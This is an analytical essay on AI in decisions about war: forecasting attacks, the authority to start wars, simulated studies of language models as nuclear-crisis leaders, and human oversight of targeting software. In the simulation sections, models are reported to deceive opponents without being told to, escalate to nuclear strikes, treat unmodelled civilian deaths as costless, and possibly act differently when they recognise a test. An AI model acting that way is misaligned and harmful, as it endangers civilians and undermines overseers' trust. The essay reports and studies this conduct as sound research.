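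The decision to start a war often depends on a forecast of what the other side is about to do. Erskine and Miller report that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have already tested systems for anticipating attacks. Scale AI promotes a military version of Meta's Llama language model for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities.

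Because surprise attacks are rare, even an accurate system's warnings can be mostly false. Suppose a rival is about to attack in ten of 1,000 crises. A system detects nine of those ten and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other crises. That produces about 50 false alarms, so only 9 of its 59 warnings, or about 15 per cent, are right. A leader who hears that the system catches 90 per cent of attacks could easily conclude that its latest warning is 90 per cent likely to be right, and strike first.

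The leader might never discover the mistake. If he attacks and the rival fights back, nobody can observe whether the rival would have attacked otherwise. The false alarm may even enter the system's records as a success. Filler also warns that a confident prediction may make leaders feel compelled to strike, and that a single probability can make a preventive war look like ordinary risk management.

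The KGB, the Soviet security service, tried something similar with far simpler technology. *Warbots*, Emma Salisbury's review in War on the Rocks, describes VRYAN, a KGB computer model built to warn of an American nuclear strike. It processed data on more than 40,000 measures. No such strike had ever happened, so the KGB could not check which measures would change before one. Salisbury doubts that the model brought the world close to nuclear war, but she uses it to show how officials can come to rely on a system they don't understand.

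Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to respond to better prediction with more disinformation, new tactics and attempts to corrupt the data. Enemies may also place targets where an attack would cause moral outrage. Brenner (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*. He expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting, but says analysts cannot rely on it for judgement and often lack adequate data because of legal limits, secrecy rules and spoofing by other AI systems.

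Human forecasters work with the same scarce and corrupted data, so these problems do not prove that people do better. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, describes a small test in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?* He asked a language model how likely Russia was to invade Ukraine. The model's training data ended in summer 2021, months before the invasion of February 2022. Nine times out of ten, it rated an invasion "likely", which on the British intelligence scale he used means a probability of 60 to 79 per cent. It also generated a discussion of President Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights, and a critique of parts of a leading expert's portrait of him.

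The result is impressive, but it is one case, and Payne chose it after he knew the outcome. A proper test would include many crises that ended peacefully, to find out how often the model would have rated an invasion likely in those too.

Using several AI systems could offer some protection against a false alarm. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect them to develop their own AI tools, which could give a president conflicting assessments in a crisis. They see this as an added difficulty, but it could also help, because a disagreement gives the president a reason to ask what each system has missed. However, agencies that buy the same model or share the same corrupted data could all reach the same wrong assessment.

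### When the aim changes during a war

In his 2021 book *I, Warbot*, Payne argued that machines could be brilliant at tactics but would be naive about strategy. According to Salisbury's review, he drew on Margaret Boden's distinction between three types of creativity. Exploratory creativity searches a known set of possibilities, and machines are excellent at it. Combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas in new ways. Transformational creativity changes the terms of the problem, and Salisbury considers this entirely beyond AI. A second review, published by NDU Press (2023), adds that Payne thought machines lacked empathy.

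Indonesia's war with separatists in Aceh shows why changing the problem matters. As Harper recounts, government forces had a strong advantage by May 2004, and many analysts expected them to win. In December a tsunami devastated the province. The government could have used the disaster to defeat the rebels. Instead it let in 195 humanitarian agencies, accepted support from 16 foreign militaries and moved half of its 40,000 troops to relief work. The rebels declared an immediate ceasefire, and within ten months the two sides had signed a peace agreement that gave Aceh special autonomy.

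Harper finds it hard to imagine an AI system doing better, and she warns that relying on such systems could mean missing opportunities for peace. She accepts that the tsunami was not the only cause of the settlement. A program instructed to compare plans for defeating the rebels would not have proposed a settlement, however good its forecasts were. A current language model would probably mention a ceasefire if someone asked it a broad enough question, but someone would first have to realise that the tsunami was a reason to ask.

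Human leaders also often fail to reconsider their aims in a war. Governments close to victory rarely stop to help the enemy's civilians, which is partly why Aceh is a striking example. The case supports keeping a war's aims open to question, but it is much weaker evidence that only people can think of new ones.

### Language models and values

Payne revises part of his argument in his later essay. He cites a study in which the language model GPT-4 passed tests of its ability to recognise that other people hold false beliefs. He also describes Meta's system Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy online by negotiating with people who apparently didn't realise it was a machine. He concludes that language models have some insight into other minds, but hopes nobody seriously proposes outsourcing geopolitical decisions to them.

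In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. He reports that they reasoned about their opponents' beliefs, assessed their own abilities and attempted deception without being told to. Deceiving an opponent in a simulation does not show that a model can detect a real government's lies, but these results make it hard to maintain that such systems only classify images and extend trends.

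Erskine and Miller deny that any of this amounts to judgement. They argue that language models may appear to deliberate, understand and reflect on themselves, but "they possess none of these capacities", because they work by predicting which symbol comes next. Payne agrees that his model was, at a basic level, matching words by probability, but he says that something new emerged from the process. The two sides disagree about what to call the result, and more experiments of the same kind may not settle that.

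Suppose a commander asks a language model how heavily to weigh a civilian building, and the model outputs a value of 3 for H with a page of careful reasons. If she enters 3 into the targeting software, the model has specified the payoffs, which is how Goldfarb and Lindsay define judgement. So the rule that machines predict and people judge no longer describes a limit on what software can produce.

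It still matters where the number came from. The number depends on the text the model learned from, how its developers trained it and how the commander worded the question. A different wording might have produced a 9. The aims a model is given can also have a large effect. In one set of crisis simulations described in War on the Rocks, the models chose ways out of the crisis until the researchers gave one side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. The people who wrote that objective supplied a good part of the judgement.

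An officer's values also come from sources he did not choose, such as his upbringing, his training and the army's habits. The origin of a machine's values is therefore not enough to disqualify it from exercising judgement. This does not settle whether it has the authority to apply those values on a country's behalf.

### Authority to start a war

An AI system, however capable it becomes, has no right to take a country to war, just as a foreign general would have no right to do so even if his judgement were better than the president's. This lack of authority is a more durable objection than any claim about what machines cannot do, since new models keep disproving such claims.

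Other states and a country's own citizens expect a government to justify a war. Britain, for example, held an inquiry into its reasons for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Erskine and Miller warn that a state that based such a decision on an opaque system might be unable to explain it, or even to understand it fully. A language model can write out its reasons, but a persuasive explanation need not describe how the model reached its recommendation. Governments have also long gone to war on secret intelligence that the public could not examine, and records of human meetings can mislead, but an inquiry can question the people who attended.

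Relying on such systems could also affect leaders' own judgement. According to Erskine and Miller, Renic argues that leaders would fail to develop the moral and political wisdom they need to ask the right questions about war. Vold expects well-designed support to strengthen their reasoning. Both positions are plausible, but neither is yet backed by measurements of leaders. The outcome probably depends on whether leaders use a system to test their own view or to avoid forming one.

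A legislature could try to solve the problem of authority by passing a law that lets a system launch a counter-attack under stated conditions. The legislators would then be making the judgement themselves when they wrote the conditions. Goldfarb and Lindsay's analysis implies that this works only if people can define the right conditions in advance. That is feasible for shooting down a missile but much harder for starting a war, because a rival who learns the conditions can stop just short of meeting them, and a third party who wants the two states to fight can try to fake them.

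## How do language models behave when they act as leaders or commanders?

Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises often escalate, but how often depends heavily on the rules of the simulation and the wording of the question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two influential experiments from 2024. In the first, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended with the use of nuclear weapons. In the second, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed when the researchers changed the scenario.

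Three studies from 2026 tested newer models, and all three included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so readers can compare how one model behaves under very different rules.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne's simulation set GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and the models tried to deceive their opponents without being told to. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The two sides were invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with far more warheads and the other with a much larger army.

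On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then publicly signalled what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war.

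The side that chose the higher number generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. A lead of five points won the game outright. Otherwise, play continued for up to 40 turns, or until a deadline of 12 to 20 turns in 12 of the games.

Claude reached level 450 or higher in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Level 450 is a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, and Payne reports these figures as rates of tactical nuclear use. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because levels 850 and 950 are threats of a strategic attack, and a model that went straight to threatening cities would count as having used a weapon.

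No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times out of about 650. Payne suggests that training may make concessions hard for models to choose, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possible explanation is the scoring, since a side that conceded while its opponent stood firm lost territory at once, and no negotiated settlement could end the game.

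GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. It reached level 450 in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of its games without one. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, but lost all four of its games against other models without one. In one scenario, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It described nuclear use as extremely dangerous, but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then made a limited nuclear strike and won.

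The deadline may not explain all of this change, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, and failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, defeat would end the nation's independence. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of these stories. The mineral race is the clearest evidence for a deadline effect because losing meant economic and technological decline rather than annihilation, though its winner-takes-all rule also raised the stakes.

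### Accidents and misread signals

A model's action became full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent enemy attack. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a nuclear signal, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into full nuclear war. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these two outcomes as GPT-5.2's choices, but his main text makes clear that they were accidents.

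The rule also shows why repeated nuclear signalling is dangerous. If two sides each spend ten turns at nuclear level, with a 10 per cent risk of accident per action, the chance of at least one is 88 per cent. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended. GPT-5.2 had described its tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but its opponent would have seen only an attack on its capital and cities.

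Models also misread deliberate moves. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict. At middle levels, which ran from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adapt. Claude made a similar mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff against GPT-5.2, when it was close to total victory and took its opponent's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. An opponent's past restraint can be a poor guide to what it will do when it is about to lose.

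Threats seldom calmed the crisis, and opponents moved to a lower level after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. The outcome also depended heavily on which models played each other. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These games used different scenarios, so the choice of model explains only part of the difference.

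### Recommendations on a single question

Jensen and colleagues tested models as advisers instead of players. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In one, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. The researchers varied which real country was receiving the advice and added sentences that increased the pressure on it. They gave every version to eight models five times, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. Four of the study's seven authors work for Scale AI, the contractor involved in Thunderforge, so the company has a commercial interest in military uses of these models.

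For each escalation question, a model had to recommend one of five courses:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, from China's Zhipu AI. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

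The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. A president who asked only once would see one confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

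Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving five identical answers for 72 per cent of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Repeating a question tests only whether a model's advice is stable, so consistent answers may still be bad advice.

The share of nuclear options depended more on which country the models advised than on the added pressure. Averaged across all eight models, it was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. For GLM the figures were 55 and 13 per cent. Some of this may reflect real policy, since states differ in how readily they threaten nuclear use. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The study cannot establish how much of the difference comes from sound knowledge and how much from stereotype.

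This matters if a military staff uses a model to play the enemy in a planning exercise. A model that readily recommends nuclear threats for North Korea could make a North Korean attack look more likely than it is, and so strengthen the case for striking first. The model could also be right about North Korea. We can't tell from the benchmark, which tested only what models recommend to a state and did not measure how well they forecast that state's behaviour.

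Pressure had a smaller effect. The researchers added a sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another mentioning the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, the two sentences raised the share of nuclear options by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change.

### Why the two studies give different rates

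The two studies' figures do not contradict each other, because they count different things. Payne's 86 per cent is the share of games in which a model reached the nuclear threshold at least once, while Jensen and colleagues' figure of under 2 per cent is a share of individual answers. If each decision were independent, a model that recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent of its decisions would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 26 per cent of 15-turn games.

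Measured per decision, the gap between Payne's results and the benchmark is much smaller than the headline figures suggest, but it remains. Payne's tables list 28 actions at level 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. The final turns of the 21 games could add at most 42 more, two per game. These actions therefore made up roughly 4 to 11 per cent of about 650 choices, compared with under 2 per cent in the benchmark. If threats are included, the figures are at least 41 per cent in Payne's games and 8 to 23 per cent in the benchmark.

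The models chose nuclear options less often than chance in the benchmark's escalation questions and more often than chance in Payne's game. Random choice would have produced a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time in the benchmark and 33 per cent in the game, so the share of nuclear options on offer does not explain the difference.

The rules probably explain much of the remaining difference. Payne's models gained territory by escalating further than their opponents, who were escalating too. By turn 10, a model might have lost half its army, and its opponent might have broken several promises. The benchmark had no score or opponent, and each question started afresh. The studies also used different versions of Claude and Gemini. Payne's results are better evidence of how a crisis can build up, while the benchmark is better evidence of the first answer an adviser might give.

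### How language changes the decision

The language in which a model reasons can also affect its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a ten-round board game. Each model advised Alpha, a nuclear-armed nation, against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch would eliminate Beta and guarantee victory. Alpha was losing badly in one version, level with Beta in another, and so far ahead in the third that it would win without launching. Touchent ran each version 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

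Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs where Alpha was winning, but in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese runs. When Alpha was losing, the language made little difference, with rates of 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched far less often than Sonnet except when Alpha was losing. In that case, Opus launched in 90 per cent of English runs and 43 per cent of Japanese runs.

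Touchent also tested the language of the prompt separately from the language of the reasoning, by telling Sonnet which language to write its analysis in. The test used the version in which Alpha was already winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. When both the prompt and the reasoning were in Japanese, the rate was 7 per cent.

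The instruction to write out a full analysis in English more than doubled the launch rate, even though it sounds like a sensible precaution. Without that instruction, the same English prompt had produced launches in only 40 per cent of runs.

Reasoning in Japanese therefore reduced escalation in some models, but it would be a poor general safeguard. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, showed no Japanese effect, and most of those five launched almost every time in every language. When Alpha was already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched 13 per cent of the time in Japanese, compared with 53 per cent in English, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. An army whose officers speak several languages could get different advice from the same system depending on which language they used.

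Touchent suggests that Japanese carries more associations with the victims of nuclear weapons. Moral terms appeared more often in Sonnet's Japanese reasoning than in its English reasoning, although the prompts contained none. The explanation is uncertain, partly because another Claude model translated the prompts and may have introduced small differences. However, translation cannot explain the fall from 93 to 37 per cent, because both conditions used the same English prompt.

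### What the models did about civilians

Civilian lives were at stake in these simulations, but the rules did not penalize civilian deaths. In Payne's game, a nuclear exchange reduced military forces and changed control of territory, but the score did not count the people killed. Touchent deliberately left any mention of civilians, suffering or ethics out of the prompt.

The models filled this gap in different ways. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 often ruled out attacks on population centres in its reasoning, even when it chose nuclear strikes. Gemini threatened a full nuclear launch against its opponent's population centres. Claude never chose full nuclear war, but in 10 of its 14 games it escalated as far as threatening to destroy major cities unless the enemy surrendered.

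GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Touchent's board game, where it launched in almost every run, even when it was already winning. Launching destroyed an entire nation that could not fight back. In one of these runs, it treated a cost that the prompt left out as zero, writing in its reasoning that there was "no modeled cost".

Sonnet sometimes mentioned harm to civilians without being prompted. In the English runs where Alpha was already winning, it launched in only one of the 13 answers that contained moral language, compared with 11 of the 17 that did not. The model produced its reasoning and its decision together, so this difference does not prove that thinking about civilians caused the restraint. Touchent also chose the list of moral terms after reading the answers. A more direct test would be to add an estimate of civilian deaths to the prompt and compare the launch rates.

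### Do the games distort the results?

Critics can reasonably object that these games reward aggression. GPT-5.2's results show how much the rules matter:

| Task | What the rules rewarded | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis game without a deadline | Going further than the opponent | Reached level 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Crisis game with a deadline | Holding more territory when time ran out | Reached level 450 or higher in 100% of games |
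| Adviser answering one question | Nothing | Recommended nuclear use in under 0.01% of answers and nuclear threats in 15% |
| Last move against a defenceless opponent | Launching, which guaranteed victory | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on language and situation |

No single row of the table can establish how often models use nuclear weapons in general, but the games are still relevant because real users also give systems goals. A commander who asks for the fastest way to reopen the Strait of Hormuz has set a goal without mentioning most of the harm that pursuing it could cause. The crisis simulations described in War on the Rocks also suggest that goals matter, because the models found ways out of the crisis until the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

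An instruction to win did not make every model attack. In Touchent's board game, the models read in their prompt that their leaders expected them to win, but Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in the English-language games when Alpha was level or ahead. Training evidently makes some difference, although an outsider cannot tell which part of the training is responsible.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are in a game. Touchent called the task an academic simulation because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. This suggests that models can behave in a game in ways they would not in response to a plain question. But refusal is not a dependable safeguard. When Jensen and colleagues told models that they were advisers on nuclear decisions and named real countries, the models refused only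 six times in about 380,000 responses.

No one knows whether a model would be more cautious in a real war than in a test. It might take more care if the deaths were real, or it might recognise a test and act more cautiously there than it would in a war. It may also be unable to tell the difference, because armed forces rehearse with the same software that they use in operations, and exercises are meant to look real.

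A more serious weakness is that none of the three 2026 studies had people play the same game or answer the same questions. Payne compares his results with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. But real leaders face consequences that no game can reproduce, and people given Payne's scoring rules might also have escalated. Lamparth's team did compare models with experts, but in a game without nuclear weapons. The evidence that models are more aggressive than people therefore comes from older models and a different kind of crisis.

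Payne points out that the historical record is short. No crisis between major powers has ended in nuclear use, so nobody knows how much pressure human restraint would withstand. The models' behaviour is still alarming compared with that record, but it does not show that a human in the same position would act safely.

Payne's tournament had only 21 games, so a single game can move a model's result by about 7 percentage points. The benchmark has far more data, but two people wrote its scenarios, and its multiple-choice format left out actions that an adviser might suggest. When the researchers repeated a small sample of questions with a "none of the above" option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation. The absence of concessions in Payne's game may therefore depend partly on what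 the rules allowed models to offer.

Developers have released newer models since these tests, and a later version may be more cautious or more aggressive. The studies do not show a clear trend, because each tested different versions under different rules. None of them tested Grok, the model that is inside Maven, according to Stanley's sworn declaration. A military version of a model would also have its own instructions, documents and software tools, which could change its answers.

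### Using the results to judge advice

These experiments show that a language model's advice can change for reasons unrelated to the merits of the decision, such as chance or the language of the analysis, which makes a single answer a poor basis for a strategic choice. Whether leaders would notice this problem depends on how people respond to AI advice, which the experiments did not test. They also do not establish how likely a model is to start a war.

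Suppose American military staff ask a model whether to attack Iran's power supply before a ceasefire offer expires. They could ask several times, with and without the deadline, and also have the model answer as an adviser to Iran. They could add expected civilian deaths and the option of extending the talks to the prompt. If the model recommends bombing with the deadline but negotiation without it, the president should know that before he sees the advice. These checks would take minutes and could reveal an unstable recommendation, though a consistent one could still be wrong.

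There is less evidence on how models choose conventional targets than on how they act in a nuclear crisis. In the Jensen benchmark, models recommended using conventional force in 15 to 26 per cent of escalation answers, but the study did not test whether they would choose to bomb a power station or a military base. A model that does well on one subject may do badly on another. Claude was among the models least likely to recommend nuclear options in a crisis, but it advised against cooperating on arms control in 54 per cent of its answers. A defence ministry would therefore need to test the exact system it plans to use, on the decisions it plans to use it for.

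## Does a human who approves AI advice still decide, and who answers for the result?

A person who approves a system's advice still makes the decision if they could have discovered that the advice was wrong and were free to refuse it. Officials often treat the approval as the safeguard. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes the Israeli military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, and Hegseth gave the US Senate a similar assurance. But in September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

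### How approval becomes a formality

In a hypothetical case, a major reviews recommended strikes on a screen that shows a warehouse, a score of 0.92 and two buttons. The software has picked the warehouse from several hundred sites, and she doesn't see the ones it left out. She also sees its recommendation before forming her own view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on AI agents in general, reviews research finding that people agree with a system more often when they see its answer first, an effect called anchoring.

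She has four minutes, but the images, intercepted calls and database entry behind the score would take an hour to review. The screen doesn't show that the entry is four years old, or that two apparently separate reports came from the same informant.

She can approve the strike by pressing a button, but to reject it she must type a reason and expect a call from her superior. If she rejects it and a launcher in the warehouse later kills soldiers, the log will identify her, but if she approves it and the warehouse turns out to hold food, the log will show that she followed the system.

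The officer's incentives could also push her the other way, towards holding fire. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people blamed harmful action more than equally harmful inaction. An army can change these incentives by choosing which decision she must explain.

A major reviewing AI recommendations is tired by the sixtieth, and the previous 59 all looked sound. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reliable software can make this worse. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Over months, the major also loses practice at assessing targets unaided. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because automation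 erodes the skills people need when it fails.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person placed at the end of an AI-assisted decision process can be "ornamental rather than meaningful". She adds that focusing on the last step diverts scrutiny from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

Reviews can be more thorough than the major's. The Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations where experts weighed the intelligence on a target that a system had found, and the risks, military gain and legality of striking it. Disputed press reports about Lavender describe far shorter reviews.

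### A time budget

A simple calculation shows how much checking a given pace allows. If R reviewers each have h hours for review, N targets arrive, and k people must check each target separately, the minutes available per check are

m = (60 × R × h) / (N × k)

The table assumes ten reviewers working eight hours each. These staffing figures are illustrative because armed forces rarely publish how many people review targets or for how long. The middle row uses the average daily pace of the US campaign in Iran, and the last row uses the daily capacity that Kurilla claimed for his system.

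| Targets per day | Minutes each, one check | Minutes each, two separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 24 |
| 340 | 14 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

A commander who must personally approve every strike has little time to consider each one. With four hours a day for approvals, she could spend 42 seconds on each of 340 targets, or 14 seconds on each of 1,000. To give each of 1,000 targets two separate half-hour checks, an army would need 125 reviewers working eight hours each. It would still need them with software that lets 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000.

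Average review times can mislead because some targets need little thought. Ten reviewers could spend one minute on each of 800 radars in open desert and have 20 minutes for each of 200 buildings in cities. But if the targeting software also sorts the easy cases from the hard ones, a clinic that it mistakes for a radar site will get the one-minute check. Staff can also review targets for weeks before a war starts, as long as someone checks again before the strike that nothing has changed.

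### Too much trust and too little

Armed forces have made both errors, trusting automated systems too much and too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Failures in the automated tracking and identification systems contributed, as did an established practice of relying on the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

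Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out who relies on AI advice. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had finished testing.

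People moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 29 per cent, compared with 19 per cent among the least familiar and 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to use a tool but not enough to recognise its limits. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

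A group of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task in 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

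This suggests that military education can reduce automation bias, but the comparison has weaknesses. Cadets are not experienced officers, and the surveys took place three years apart, one before and one after chatbots became common. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, which was barely better than guessing and gave them good reason to take advice.

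Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and civilians in 45 per cent, and conclude that distrust was more common than overtrust. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer, but they list 516 such trials for cadets, almost as many as the roughly 519 easy rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then be counted as having rejected correct advice.

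*Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), provides better evidence of distrust. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. This aversion was especially strong when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

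That result is good evidence against the claim that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But reluctance to approve a strike that would kill many civilians may be sound judgement. It is an error only if the strike was lawful and worth the harm it would cause, which is harder to establish than an aircraft's identity.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which people had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians. Participants trusted a robot far too readily, reversing their identifications when it disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

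There is evidence about officers' attitudes to AI in strategic decisions, but little about their behaviour. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI systems with varying features (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. An officer who values human control in a survey may still accept a machine's plan in a crisis.

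None of these experiments tested commanders taking advice from a language model. Perry's *Trust but Verify* scores language models for military decision support on their character, competence and control, but does not assess the officers who would use them. Mitchell and colleagues cite civilian studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A commander who reads a well-written case for escalation could make the same mistake.

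### Conditions for an effective review

The research suggests several conditions for an effective review:

- The reviewer records a view of the evidence before seeing the recommendation.
- The screen shows where each piece of evidence came from, how old it is and what contradicts it.
- A minimum review time limits how many targets a team can approve in a day.
- Approving a strike requires as much explanation as rejecting one.
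- Reviewers rotate, and they regularly practise without the software.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, training and deliberate points of friction for AI agents in general. These measures take time, which armies hope to save by using the software. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, so explanations are not enough by themselves.

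An army can test whether its reviewers catch bad AI recommendations by planting some in an exercise. If a team reviews 950 sound recommendations and 50 bad ones, and rejects only ten of the bad ones, it has approved 80 per cent of the errors. The army should also count how many sound recommendations the team rejects, because a team that rejected everything would catch every error. These results would give legislators better evidence of human control than an assurance that a person approves each strike.

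### What the commander must judge

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, places the duties of precaution and proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

Commanders do not have to gather the facts themselves. They have always relied on staff estimates, so they can also use a machine estimate as an input. If software predicts that a strike on a command post will kill 12 civilians, the commander can use that number as evidence of the expected loss. She still has to decide whether 12 deaths would be excessive and find out which deaths the estimate leaves out.

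How much she may rely on the number is less certain. *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by the Dutch officers and scholars Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, treats proportionality assessments based on AI-generated data as an open question. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. By that test, a commander's reliance on the software would be harder to justify if she knew it had mistaken two clinics for barracks the week before.

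Legal debate about verifying targets with AI software has focused on operators, especially their time, knowledge and biases, according to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*. But staff who update their database before a war may prevent more errors than an operator who gets an extra minute per target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, holds that AI should support human decision-makers, not replace them. It has made more specific recommendations for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. In 2021 it called for a ban on those that have unpredictable effects or target people. For the rest, it recommended supervision by people who can intervene, and limits on use, including on targets, duration, area and scale. Limiting the scale at which decision-support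 software is used would give reviewers more time per target.

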